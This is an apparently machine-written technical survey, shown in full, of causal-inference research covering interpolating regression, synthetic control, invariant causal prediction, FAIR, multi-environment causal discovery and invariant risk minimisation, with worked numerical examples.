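The usual formula for standard errors also does not work under interpolation, because it relies on residuals. Shen and colleagues replace these with leave-one-out residuals, the errors in predicting each person from a model fitted to all the others. A formula gives all of them without refitting the model. The resulting estimate of the noise variance is conservative, meaning that it is too large on average.

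### Averaging over exact fits

Spiess, Imbens and Venugopal (2023), in *Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference*, found that adding variables can improve a model's predictions even after it fits the training data perfectly. They trained regressions on 3,000 people to predict wages, using up to 8,408 variables made by dividing eight original variables into categories and combining them. The error peaked at 3,000 variables, where the regression first fitted every training wage exactly, and fell as more were added. The best of the models that fitted the training data exactly predicted the average wage of groups of 50 or 100 people better than a regression on the original eight variables.

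Their second case is synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in one treated place by using a weighted average of untreated places, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Spiess and colleagues imitated California's smoking rate by fitting weights for up to 20 other states to data from 1984 to 1986, then predicted the rate for 1987 and 1988. When several sets of weights fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squares. The average error fell steadily as they added states, with no peak.

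For example, suppose California's rate is 100 in the only training year, and states A, B and C have rates of 80, 120 and 100. C alone fits perfectly, and so does an equal mix of A and B. The minimum-norm solution gives each state a weight of one third. If the rates in the next year are 70, 120 and 98, these three solutions predict 98, 95 and 96. The last is a weighted average of the other two, with two thirds of the weight on 95.

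Spiess and colleagues prove that the solution for a larger set of states is always a weighted average of the solutions that leave one state out. The same holds for minimum-norm regression once it interpolates. The squared error of a weighted average is never larger than the same weighted average of the squared errors. The larger model therefore does at least as well as a randomly chosen smaller one, as long as the averaging doesn't systematically give more weight to the worse solutions.

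This is a comparison with other models, so it doesn't show that the error is small. Both tests also used only untreated outcomes, since California's anti-smoking law took effect in 1989. They support using these models to predict what would have happened without treatment, but an effect estimate also requires that the states' earlier relationship would have continued.

### Estimators that disagree about the same people

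Errors can partly cancel in an average effect, but not in conditional effects. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) compared estimators of conditional effects on two standard datasets, divided into 468 and 173 subgroups. They found pairs of estimators with similar accuracy whose estimates differed by more than 0.04 in at least 1 per cent of the subgroups. Some pairs used different methods, and others used the same method on different parts of the data.

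These results show that such disagreements occur, but not how often, because Behzad and colleagues selected pairs that disagreed. They also counted two estimators as similarly accurate if their mean squared errors differed by up to 0.05, which is the square of about 0.22, so one estimator in a pair could be much worse than the other.

When models disagree about a treatment's effect, ordinary held-out prediction error can't settle which is right, because it measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the treatment people actually received. Suppose one model's predictions are too high by 1 both with and without treatment. Its estimated effect is right because the errors cancel. A second model's predictions are too high by 0.9 with treatment and too low by 0.9 without it. This model has the smaller prediction error, but its estimated effect is too high by 1.8. We also can't compare the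 estimates with each person's actual effect, because nobody's outcome is observed both with and without treatment.

Behzad and colleagues adapted a procedure that makes two estimators agree. It collects the subgroups for which one estimator's effect exceeds the other's by more than a threshold. At least one of the two must be wrong about the average effect in this collection, so the procedure estimates that average from the same data and corrects the estimator that is further from it. After at most 18 rounds, nearly all disagreements had disappeared. But the estimate used for the correction also relies on unconfoundedness and overlap, so if those assumptions fail, the two estimators can end up agreeing on a wrong answer.

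A randomised experiment provides a better test because its propensity scores are known. We can use them to calculate Kato and Imaizumi's transformed outcomes for held-out people and measure how well each estimator predicts them. Kato and Imaizumi prove that an estimator's excess error on the transformed outcomes equals its excess error on the effects, so with enough data, the better estimator will predict the transformed outcomes more accurately.

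We can also check a single subgroup's effect directly. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) shows that if we define subgroups using separate data, the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated members is a consistent estimate of the subgroup's effect. But for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, detecting a difference of 0.04 at two standard errors requires about 1,250 treated and 1,250 untreated people per subgroup, or almost 1.2 million people for 468 subgroups.

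## How do several environments reveal the causes of an outcome?

The first section described three models of a gene X and a trait Y that give the same distribution, so data from one environment can't separate them. Suppose that in a second environment, something raises the noise variance of X by 2. The variance of X then rises from 2 to 4 in all three models. If X causes Y, the slope from regressing Y on X stays at 0.5. In the other two models, the covariance stays at 1, so the slope falls to 0.25. We don't need to know what changed the noise in X, as long as it didn't change Y's mechanism.

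### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). If nothing intervenes on Y's own mechanism and no hidden variable confounds it, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, whatever happens to the other variables. The distribution of Y given one of its effects, or given only some of its causes, can change.

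ICP has three steps:

1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test whether Y depends on the subset in the same way in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

The linear version of ICP tests whether a subset's regression coefficients and residual variance are the same in every environment. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5 per cent of the time, then with probability at least 95 per cent, every variable ICP returns is a direct cause.

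The set of true causes passes the test with probability at least 95 per cent. When it passes, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so the intersection contains only true causes. Errors in the other tests can't invalidate this 95 per cent guarantee, so ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets tested. It also doesn't assume faithfulness.

### A cause and an effect

In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, let Y := X₁ + U and X₂ := Y + U₂. In the baseline environment, X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. In a second environment the variance of U₂ is 2, and in a third the variance of X₁ is 2 instead. The table gives the regression coefficients for each set of predictors. The top row has no predictors, so it gives the variance of Y.

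| Predictors | Baseline | Noisier X₂ | More variable X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

More noise makes X₂ a worse indicator of Y, so its coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.5 when it is the only predictor, and from 0.5 to 0.33 when X₁ is also included. When X₁ is the only predictor, its coefficient and the residual variance both stay at 1.

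With only the first two environments, however, ICP identifies no causes. The set {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y hasn't changed. This result is justified because the fork X₁ ← Y → X₂ could produce exactly the same data in both environments.

With the baseline and the third environment, the empty set now fails, while {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, so ICP correctly returns X₁. With all three environments, only {X₁} passes.

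### When the environments differ too little

With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so ICP makes no causal claims. Given unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the set it returns but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues prove that in linear models with normal noise, ICP finds all the direct causes if, for each predictor, some environment has an intervention that targets only that predictor and changes its mean or variance. If one direct cause of Y has arrows coming into it from all the others, intervening on it alone almost always reveals the whole set.

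Interventions on an outcome's causes can also leave its distribution unchanged. Let Y := X₁ + X₂ + U and X₂ := −X₁ + N, where N has the same distribution as X₁, with mean zero. In the baseline environment, X₁ + X₂ equals N. Setting X₁ to 0 leaves the sum equal to N, and setting X₂ to 0 makes it equal to X₁, which has the same distribution. Y is distributed identically in all three environments, so ICP returns the empty set, although X₁ and X₂ are both causes of Y.

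ICP also returns fewer variables when samples are small, because wrong subsets are harder to reject, but the guarantee still holds. In 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its error rate within 5 per cent, while every alternative had an error rate of at least 40 per cent in some settings. ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method based on linear non-Gaussian models.

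Environments can arise without planned experiments, and researchers can even create them by splitting one observational dataset by a variable that Y doesn't affect, such as something that happened before Y. If they split by Y or one of its effects, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the selection would change how Y depends on its causes.

### Replacing the tests with networks

The same principle applies to nonlinear mechanisms. A subset of predictors passes the general test if Y has the same conditional distribution given that subset in every environment. The direct causes pass for any mechanism, even if the noise isn't additive. But such tests are difficult with many variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional predictor, reaching about a billion with thirty predictors.

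*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tests with a single training objective, focused adversarial invariance regularisation (FAIR). FAIR extends a linear method from the same year, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which penalises a predictor if, in any environment, its errors correlate with the variables it uses.

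FAIR trains a network g to predict Y from a selected set of variables. For each environment e, a second network f looks for structure that g has missed, using only the same variables. The objective is the average over environments of

½(Y − g)² + γ·[(Y − g)·f − ½f²],

where g is trained to lower it and each f to raise it. Let r be the average of Y − g among cases in one environment with the same values of the selected variables. For those cases, the bracket averages r·f − ½f², which is largest at f = r and then equals ½r². The penalty therefore measures how far g is from the best prediction that its variables allow in that environment. It vanishes only if the same g is best everywhere.

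The restriction on f is essential. In the chain, the causal predictor g = X₁ leaves U as the error, and X₂ contains information about U. If f could use X₂, it would predict part of this error, and FAIR would penalise the causal predictor.

For linear predictors in the first two environments of the table, using X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1 and no penalty. Adding X₂ lowers the error to 0.6, but the best coefficients then differ between environments, which adds a penalty of γ/120. The objective contains half the squared error, so dropping X₂ is better when γ exceeds 24. Gu and colleagues recommend a large value of γ, such as 36, for finding causes.

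To avoid training a separate network for every subset of inputs, FAIR multiplies each input by a random gate close to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open. A smooth approximation to the random choice makes gradient descent possible, and it gets closer to a strict choice between 0 and 1 as training goes on. Researchers can then keep the variables whose gates are nearly always open and refit the predictor.

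### What FAIR identifies

FAIR looks for the most predictive invariant set, whereas ICP takes the intersection of all invariant sets. FAIR's identification condition concerns a target set S* for which the average of Y given S* is the same function m* in all environments. The condition requires that, for any other set S, if adding S to S* would change the best prediction from the pooled data, then the best prediction from S alone differs between at least two environments.

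Gu and colleagues prove that, under this condition and some regularity assumptions, the best solution of the objective almost certainly selects all of S* and no variable that would bias the prediction, provided γ is large enough and there is enough data. It may also select harmless irrelevant variables. The error in estimating m* shrinks about as fast as if S* were known in advance. Two environments can be enough. The theorem covers only the best solution, which gradient training may not find.

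The theorem identifies a set of variables and a function, but not the weights. Error is the average squared difference between g and m*, so networks that compute the same g with rescaled or reordered weights are equally good. The theorem also guarantees little about inputs unlike those in any of the environments.

Whether S* consists of causes depends on which variables changed. In the first two environments of the chain example, FAIR selects X₁. It would also select X₁ if the true graph were the fork, where X₁ is an effect of Y. With the baseline and the third environment of the chain example, FAIR selects both X₁ and X₂, because the link from Y to X₂ is the same in both environments.

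Gu and colleagues describe S* for the general case, assuming that the effects of the interventions don't cancel out by coincidence. S* contains the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that no intervention has disturbed (directly or through another direct effect), and the other direct causes of those undisturbed effects. They call these variables "pragmatic direct causes". The set predicts Y equally well in a new environment if the only variables that change there are ones that changed before. It generally shrinks to the true direct causes only if interventions reach every direct effect of Y that isn't a descendant of another direct effect.

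### Simulations and a light tunnel

Gu and colleagues ran a simulation with 70 candidate variables and two environments. Every mechanism except Y's differed between the environments, and the variance of Y's noise also changed. Y had at least five direct causes and five direct effects. The squared error of ordinary regression coefficients stayed at about 1.5 however large the sample was. The linear version of FAIR had a squared error of about 0.01 with 1,000 observations per environment. After refitting with 5,000 observations, FAIR nearly matched a regression on the true causes.

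A more realistic test used a physical device, a tunnel in which light passes through two polarising filters. The outcome was the reading of an infrared sensor behind the filters. Five of the 11 candidates were direct causes of this reading: the intensities of three colours of light and the angles of the two filters. The second environment slightly disturbed the other sensors.

With 1,000 observations per environment, the neural version of FAIR recovered the five causes. The linear version missed both angles, because brightness depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the filters. A nonlinear version of ICP selected nothing. When the researchers strongly disturbed one sensor that an ordinarily trained network relied on, that network's R² (the share of variance explained) fell by 0.2. The refitted FAIR network performed almost exactly like a network trained only on the true causes,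 with an R² of about 0.91 whichever sensor they disturbed.

### A Bayesian version

FAIR penalises differences between environments, whereas *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models them directly. In its linear method, each predictor either helps to determine Y, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or depends on Y, with a separate coefficient in each environment. The method computes the probability of each role from the data.

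They give three conditions that together make the true set of causes identifiable. Each rules out one type of alternative set:

- If the alternative only omits causes, the omitted causes' total contribution to the mean or variance of Y must differ between environments.
- If it only adds spurious predictors, the total strength of their dependence on Y, relative to their noise, must differ between environments.
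- If it does both, the spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for the omitted causes in every environment.

The first condition fails in the first two environments of the chain example, where the variance of X₁ stays the same. The third can fail if, for example, the second environment doubles the variance of X₁ and also changes the equation for X₂ to X₂ := (7/6)·Y + noise of variance 7/6. Predicting Y from X₂ alone then gives a coefficient of 2/3 and a residual variance of 2/3 in both environments, so the effect X₂ looks as invariant as the cause X₁.

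In this situation, {X₁} and {X₂} both pass ICP's test, and their intersection is empty. FAIR with a large γ would select X₂, because its mean squared error is 0.67, compared with 1 for X₁. Such an exact match is improbable, but a near match would take a lot of data to distinguish from an exact one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough data, their method assigns nearly all the probability to the true set. The fitted model ignores some dependence between spurious predictors and causes, but the result still holds if that dependence is weak enough. The data can't determine the role of predictors that are irrelevant to Y, so a second step removes them by ordinary variable selection.

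In simulations with ten predictors, the method found the exact set of causes more often overall than ICP or EILLS. The simulated data were linear with normal noise and independent causes, as the method assumes. Different environments helped more than extra data. Three environments, including one that reversed the spurious relations, gave better results with 25 observations each than two identical environments with 50 each.

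With two or three causes, the method could often succeed even when the environments were identical, probably because independent causes of Y form a collider, which can be identified from observational data. The method would not have this advantage if the causes were correlated.

### Finding an invariant set can be intractable

ICP and EILLS search through subsets. FAIR's gates avoid this search but are not guaranteed to find the best solution. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast algorithm can succeed in every case unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

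Their problem involves linear prediction in only two environments, with the exact variances and covariances known. The task is to decide whether some set of predictors has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. They show that an algorithm for this task could also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in which one must decide whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true.

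Each clause in a 3SAT problem has three parts, and seven of the eight ways to set them satisfy the clause. The proof creates a predictor for each of these seven choices, plus one extra predictor for the whole list of clauses. In the first environment, all predictors are uncorrelated and have coefficient 1. In the second, predictors that represent contradictory choices are correlated. The coefficients match across the two environments only for a set that contains the extra predictor and one choice per clause, with no contradictions. Each solution of the 3SAT problem therefore corresponds to exactly one invariant set.

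If the 3SAT problem has exactly one solution, there is only one non-empty invariant set and the identification condition holds. Finding that set is still hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too many possible answers. Approximating it is also hard, since for d predictors no fast algorithm can always get within a relative squared error of 1/(20d). A refined proof replaces this bound with d^(−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. These are worst-case results, so particular problems may be much easier.

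Gu and colleagues also propose a faster method that examines only sets of at most k variables. For each variable, the method finds the set that includes that variable and whose best predictions vary least between environments. It then fits a regression that penalises each variable's coefficient in proportion to this smallest variation. With 100 variables and k = 2, the method examines 5,050 sets instead of about 10³⁰.

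To recover the causal coefficients, the method must also assume that each direct cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables. Suppose Y := X₁ + X₂ + U, both causes have variance 1, and their correlation is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in another. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, and the same holds for X₂. With k = 1 the method would penalise both true causes, but k = 2 is enough to show that they are invariant together.

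With a smaller penalty, the method keeps some spurious variables but predicts better in familiar conditions. In a test on the daily share returns of two property companies, it explained 13 per cent of the variance for one company and 5 per cent for the other in the worst of four later periods. Most of the other methods did worse than simply predicting the average return. Nobody knows the true causes of these returns, so the test measures only how stable the predictions are.

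### If the outcome's own mechanism changes

All these methods assume that Y's mechanism is the same in every environment. Researchers know whether a gene deletion targeted Y, but they may not know whether the hospitals they compare record the outcome differently.

The results of ICP and FAIR depend on what changes between environments. Suppose only the variance of U in the chain changes, rising from 1 to 2 in the second environment. Every set of predictors then fails ICP's test, so ICP returns nothing, which is a sign that an assumption is wrong. FAIR requires only the average of Y given its causes to stay the same. The coefficient on X₁ is still 1, while the coefficients of any set containing X₂ change, so FAIR correctly selects X₁. If the effect of X₁ on Y changes from 1 to 1.5 instead, no non-empty set is invariant, and FAIR with a large γ can only predict a constant.

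ICP can give a wrong answer if the true causes fail the test and some wrong set passes. Peters and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, ICP will still with high probability return only direct or indirect causes of Y.

They also suggest allowing for a few exceptions. If at most V environments changed Y's mechanism, a set passes as long as it is invariant in all the others, even if we don't know which those are. But this makes it easier for wrong sets to pass. With the three environments in the table and V = 1, the empty set passes in the first two and {X₁, X₂} passes in the first and third. ICP then returns nothing, although it would have identified X₁ if we had ruled out any change in Y's mechanism.

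## How many environments are enough to fix a whole causal graph?

The methods in the last section look for the causes of one outcome. To find a whole graph with them, we would have to treat each variable as the outcome in turn, each time using environments that disturb other variables but not the outcome's own mechanism. Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that three environments can be enough for a graph of any size, even if something disturbs every variable at once.

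In this setting, each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term S, and the noise terms are independent of each other. The functions are the same in every environment, but the noise distributions differ. For example, patients at one hospital may vary more in age than patients at another, while age affects blood pressure in the same way at both. One environment serves as the base and the other two are auxiliary. The changes in the noise distributions can be unknown.

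Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out, a model that uses several environments must specify what changes between them and what they share.

### The proof for two variables

Suppose X₁ := S₁ and X₂ := F(X₁, S₂), where F may be nonlinear, but X₁ and X₂ together determine S₂. The proof has four steps:

1. Write down the log-density of the data in each environment. It is the log-density of S₁, plus that of S₂, plus a volume term, log |∂S₂/∂X₂|, which accounts for how F stretches or compresses the noise.
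2. Differentiate with respect to X₁ and X₂, and subtract each auxiliary environment's derivatives from those of the base. F is the same everywhere, so the volume term cancels. Let aₑ(S₁) and bₑ(S₂) be the differences between the base and environment e in the derivatives of the two noise log-densities. The result is aₑ(S₁) + (∂S₂/∂X₁)·bₑ(S₂) for X₁ and (∂S₂/∂X₂)·bₑ(S₂) for X₂.
3. Divide the result for environment 1 by the result for environment 2. For X₂, the shared factor ∂S₂/∂X₂ cancels, which leaves R₂ = b₁(S₂)/b₂(S₂). For X₁ the two terms prevent this, so R₁ generally depends on both noise terms.
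4. Test for independence. R₂ depends only on S₂ and X₁ only on S₁, so they are independent. R₁ and X₂ both involve S₂, so they are generally dependent.

If X₂ caused X₁, the pattern would be reversed. We can compute both ratios from the densities of X₁ and X₂, without knowing F or the causal direction.

### A worked example

Let X₁ := S₁ and X₂ := X₁ + S₂, with both noise terms standard normal in the base environment. One dataset from this model isn't enough to determine the causal direction, because X₁ := 0.5X₂ + N′ fits it equally well. Suppose environment 1 shifts the means of S₁ and S₂ by 2 and 1, and environment 2 changes their variances to 2 and 4.

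The derivative of a normal log-density is (mean − value)/variance. In environment 1, this gives a₁ = −S₁ + (S₁ − 2) = −2 and b₁ = −1. In environment 2, it gives a₂ = −S₁ + S₁/2 = −0.5S₁ and b₂ = −0.75S₂. Since S₂ = X₂ − X₁, the factors are ∂S₂/∂X₁ = −1 and ∂S₂/∂X₂ = 1.

| Derivative with respect to | Base minus environment 1 | Base minus environment 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0.75S₂ − 0.5S₁ | R₁ = −1/(0.75S₂ − 0.5S₁) |
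| X₂ | −1 | −0.75S₂ | R₂ = 4/(3S₂) |

R₂ is independent of X₁, but R₁ depends on X₂, because the denominator of R₁ has a covariance of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 with X₂ in the base environment. The arrow therefore runs from X₁ to X₂.

### Environments that leave the direction open

If both auxiliary environments change only the variances, R₂ is constant, so it is independent of everything and uninformative by itself. R₁ can still identify the direction. With variances of 4 and 2 in environment 1, and 2 and 4 in environment 2, R₂ is 2/3 and R₁ is (3S₁ − 2S₂)/(2S₁ − 3S₂). R₁ equals 1 exactly when S₁ = −S₂, that is, when X₂ = 0, so R₁ and X₂ are dependent.

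If both environments change only the means, both ratios are constant and the test can't determine the direction. No other test could either, however many such environments we add, because the backward equation X₁ := 0.5X₂ + N′ fits all of them if we let the means of X₂ and N′ shift.

Coincidences can also hide the direction. Suppose environment 2 doubles both noise variances. The denominator of R₁ then becomes 0.5(S₂ − S₁), which is independent of X₂, so both directions pass. The theorem excludes such cases with a version of the faithfulness assumption. Montagna and Locatello argue that these cases are negligible because, in linear models with normal noise, they require exact equations between the noise means and variances. But an environment in which everything is equally more variable is plausible.

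### From two variables to a whole graph

A sink is a variable that causes none of the others. Montagna and Locatello prove that a variable's ratio is independent of all the other variables if and only if that variable is a sink. We can therefore find a sink, remove it and repeat the procedure on the rest.

In the fork X₃ ← X₁ → X₂, for example, the first round might remove X₂ and the second might remove X₃. This gives the causal order X₁, X₃, X₂, in which every cause comes before its effects. Independence tests can then determine which arrows exist, including whether X₃ affects X₂. With more than two auxiliary environments, we can divide them into two groups and combine the differences within each group.

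### What the theorem assumes

Besides ruling out coincidences, the theorem makes four main assumptions. The first is invertibility, which means that the values of a variable and its causes determine the variable's noise term. Additive-noise, post-nonlinear and location-scale models all satisfy this, so the theorem covers far more mechanisms than the results for a single environment. Invertibility excludes mechanisms such as Y := X + S², where the noise values S and −S give the same outcome.

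The second assumption is that there are no hidden common causes. A hidden cause adds a noise term without adding an observed variable, so the observed values no longer determine the noise. Montagna shows that when mechanisms are nonlinear, this makes the proof of an earlier version of the theorem fail.

The third is that every noise term shifts. Montagna and Locatello acknowledge that this is a strong requirement for large graphs.

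The fourth is that the functions stay fixed. If the effect of X₁ on X₂ differs between environments, the volume term and the shared factor may not cancel. Montagna and Locatello compare their environments to natural experiments, such as a study of employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which did not. That study illustrates the idea of a fixed mechanism, but it took the causal graph as given.

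### Why the number doesn't grow with the graph

Montagna's earlier theorem also needs only two auxiliary environments, but it assumes normal noise and environments that change only the variances. Its proof helps explain why so few environments can be enough for a large graph.

The proof uses second derivatives of the log-density at the point where every noise term equals its mean. In the example with variances of 4 and 2, then 2 and 4, subtracting the auxiliary environments from the base gives two matrices. H₁ has rows (−1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and H₂ has rows (−1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.75). Apart from rescaling, only two vectors v satisfy H₂v = k·H₁v for some number k:

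- (1, 1), with k = 2/3. This is the effect of S₁, which raises both variables.
- (0, 1), with k = 3/2. This is the effect of S₂, which raises only X₂.

The first noise term affects both variables and the second affects only X₂, so X₁ causes X₂.

Each noise term has a value of k as its label, and the method requires all the labels to differ. Because k can be any real number, two auxiliary environments can label any number of noise terms.

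Each experiment sets some of the variables from outside. In the worst case, we can find the direction of an arrow only if some experiment sets one of its two variables and not the other, so each variable needs a different pattern of being set or not set across the experiments. K experiments allow only 2ᴷ patterns, so 1,000 variables may require at least ten experiments. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) cites a proof that the required number grows at least as fast as log d for d variables, even if we observe all the variables and know which ones each experiment sets. If each experiment can set only one variable, d − 1 experiments are enough when there are no hidden variables, but *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that some graphs require all d when there are hidden variables and selective sampling.

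Some methods based on shifting noise also need more environments for larger graphs. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2019) trains a network to recognise which environment each observation came from, then recovers the noise terms from its last hidden layer. The theory requires the noise terms to change in sufficiently different ways across environments, which takes at least three environments for two variables and 21 for twenty. Recovering the noise terms is harder because the method doesn't first use the graph's lack of cycles. The guarantee for causal directions covers only pairs of variables, so for larger graphs the paper combines the method with the PC algorithm.

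### Can one auxiliary environment be enough?

The theorem shows that two auxiliary environments are sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that one could be enough. *Multi-Domain Causal Discovery in Bijective Causal Models* (Jalaldoust, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) also assumes fixed, invertible functions and shifting noise, and its test can work with two environments in total.

If X causes Y, the conditional density of Y given X is the density of the noise times a volume factor. Dividing this density in one environment by that in another cancels the factor, so the ratio depends only on the noise and must be independent of X. If it isn't, we can reject X → Y. In the worked example, the base and environment 2 are enough to reject X₂ → X₁, but the base and environment 1 are not.

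On 100 simulated pairs with two environments, this test found the right direction 82 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the next best method. With exact densities, any direction it rejects is wrong, but it may fail to reject a wrong direction. If no distribution changes between environments, the ratio is always 1 and the test rejects nothing.

Results on real data are harder to judge. Jalaldoust and colleagues divided about 1,100 high-school students into two environments by their distance from the nearest four-year college. In about 80 per cent of runs, the method selected race as the only direct cause of years of education, although the data also included test scores and family income. The true graph is unknown, and hidden common causes seem likely.

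### Mechanisms and counterfactuals

Under the same assumptions, and if the possible noise values form a region without gaps, three environments also determine the mechanisms, up to a relabelling of each noise term. For two variables, the argument of Montagna and Locatello runs as follows:

1. Suppose two models fit all three environments. By the first theorem, they have the same causal order. The noise of X₁ in the second model is therefore a relabelling of S₁, and the noise of X₂ is some function h(S₁, S₂).
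2. For any fixed S₁, h is invertible in S₂, so it either always increases or always decreases. Because there are no gaps, it can't switch between the two as S₁ changes.
3. In the second model, h(S₁, S₂) must be independent of S₁, so it has the same distribution for every S₁. Only one increasing function turns the distribution of S₂ into a given distribution, and likewise only one decreasing function. So h can't depend on S₁.

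Relabelling the noise doesn't affect counterfactuals. Suppose we observe X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3 in the worked example, so S₂ = 2. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would have been 2. An equivalent model might use S₂³ as its noise term. Its noise value would be 8, but its mechanism takes the cube root, so it would also give X₂ = 2. The backward model would instead leave X₂ at 3, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause.

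The auxiliary environments are needed only to rule out models with the wrong order. The second and third steps use only the base distribution, much like Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's theorem for known graphs.

When a treatment has only two values, the no-gaps condition fails, but another environment can still help. In Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's example, the outcome is U with treatment and either U − 1 or −U without it. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, both mechanisms fit the same data. Suppose the average of U rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in a second environment. Untreated outcomes then average −1/3 under the first mechanism and −2/3 under the second, so the data can distinguish them.

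### Tests on simulated data

Montagna and Locatello turned their proof into an algorithm called MCD, for Multienvironment Causal Discovery. It estimates the derivatives of the log-densities and repeatedly removes the variable that looks most like a sink. The ratios can become extremely large when a denominator is close to zero, as 4/(3S₂) does near S₂ = 0, so MCD treats each numerator and denominator as a vector and rescales it to length 1.

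They tested MCD on random graphs with 3 to 20 variables, using three environments with 3,000 observations each. On average, half of the mechanisms were linear, and the rest were random neural networks, some of which violated the invertibility assumption. The noise was normally distributed, with different means and variances in each environment. They measured error as the share of true arrows that the estimated order ruled out, which is about 0.5 for a random order. MCD's average error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20.

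Four other methods did no better than a random order. But those methods assume additive noise and use only one environment, so this comparison shows the value of extra environments, not that MCD is better than other methods that use them. Using five or seven environments instead of three made no significant difference.

Montagna's earlier algorithm was much less successful with nonlinear mechanisms. It usually found the right direction for two variables. With five variables it made only about 25 to 30 per cent fewer errors than a random order, and with ten it did no better than random. On linear data, where derivatives are easier to estimate, it made about 75 per cent fewer errors with ten variables and 30 per cent fewer with fifty.

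The algorithm also failed in most cases when the noise distribution had no peak. This fits the theory, because the proof requires a point where the derivative of the noise density is zero. The newer theorem removes this requirement. However, both algorithms have been tested only on simulated data, and Montagna and Locatello present MCD as a check on their theory rather than a practical tool.

### If only some noise terms shift

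In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, suppose only the noise of X₃ changes between environments. The joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ is then the same in every environment. If their relationship is linear with normal noise, the fork X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ fits all the environments equally well, however many there are. The data can show that X₃ is an effect of X₂, but not which way the arrow between X₁ and X₂ points.

A shift in just one of the other two noise terms can resolve this. For example, if the variance of S₁ changes, an invariance test like those in the previous section can find the direction. The ratio test doesn't work for this pair, because the conditional distribution of X₂ given X₁ hasn't changed and R₂ becomes 0/0.

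Montagna and Locatello state that the data can reveal whether some noise terms have failed to shift. They leave open which graphs remain possible in general when that happens.

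## Why do invariance methods fail in networks that fit their training data perfectly?

Methods such as FAIR detect spurious features by comparing a predictor's errors across environments. A network that fits every training example exactly has no training errors to compare, so these methods can't distinguish causes from spurious features.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method (IRM) for inputs such as photographs, where no single pixel is a cause, so searching for the right subset of inputs makes little sense. IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. It chooses Φ and w to minimise the total loss over the training environments, while requiring w to be the best classifier for those features in each environment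 separately.

Suppose 80 per cent of the cows in one environment stand on grass and 90 per cent in another. If Φ includes grass, the best classifier relies on it more in the second environment. No single classifier w is best in both environments, so the constraint excludes this representation.

Solving one optimisation problem inside another is difficult. The objective also has a familiar redundancy, since doubling Φ and halving w gives the same predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole predictor. Their practical version, IRMv1, minimises the sum over environments of

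Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as small or large. A random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy on the training environments and 17.1 per cent on the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8 and 66.9 per cent. The IRMv1 network was therefore far from fitting its training data perfectly, which would have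 required it to memorise the wrong labels.

### Why the penalty vanishes at an exact fit

For squared loss, Rₑ(w·Φ) is the average of ½(w·Φ(x) − y)². Its derivative at w = 1 is the average of

(Φ(x) − y)·Φ(x),

which is the residual times the prediction. If the network fits every training example, every residual is zero. The penalty is then zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses.

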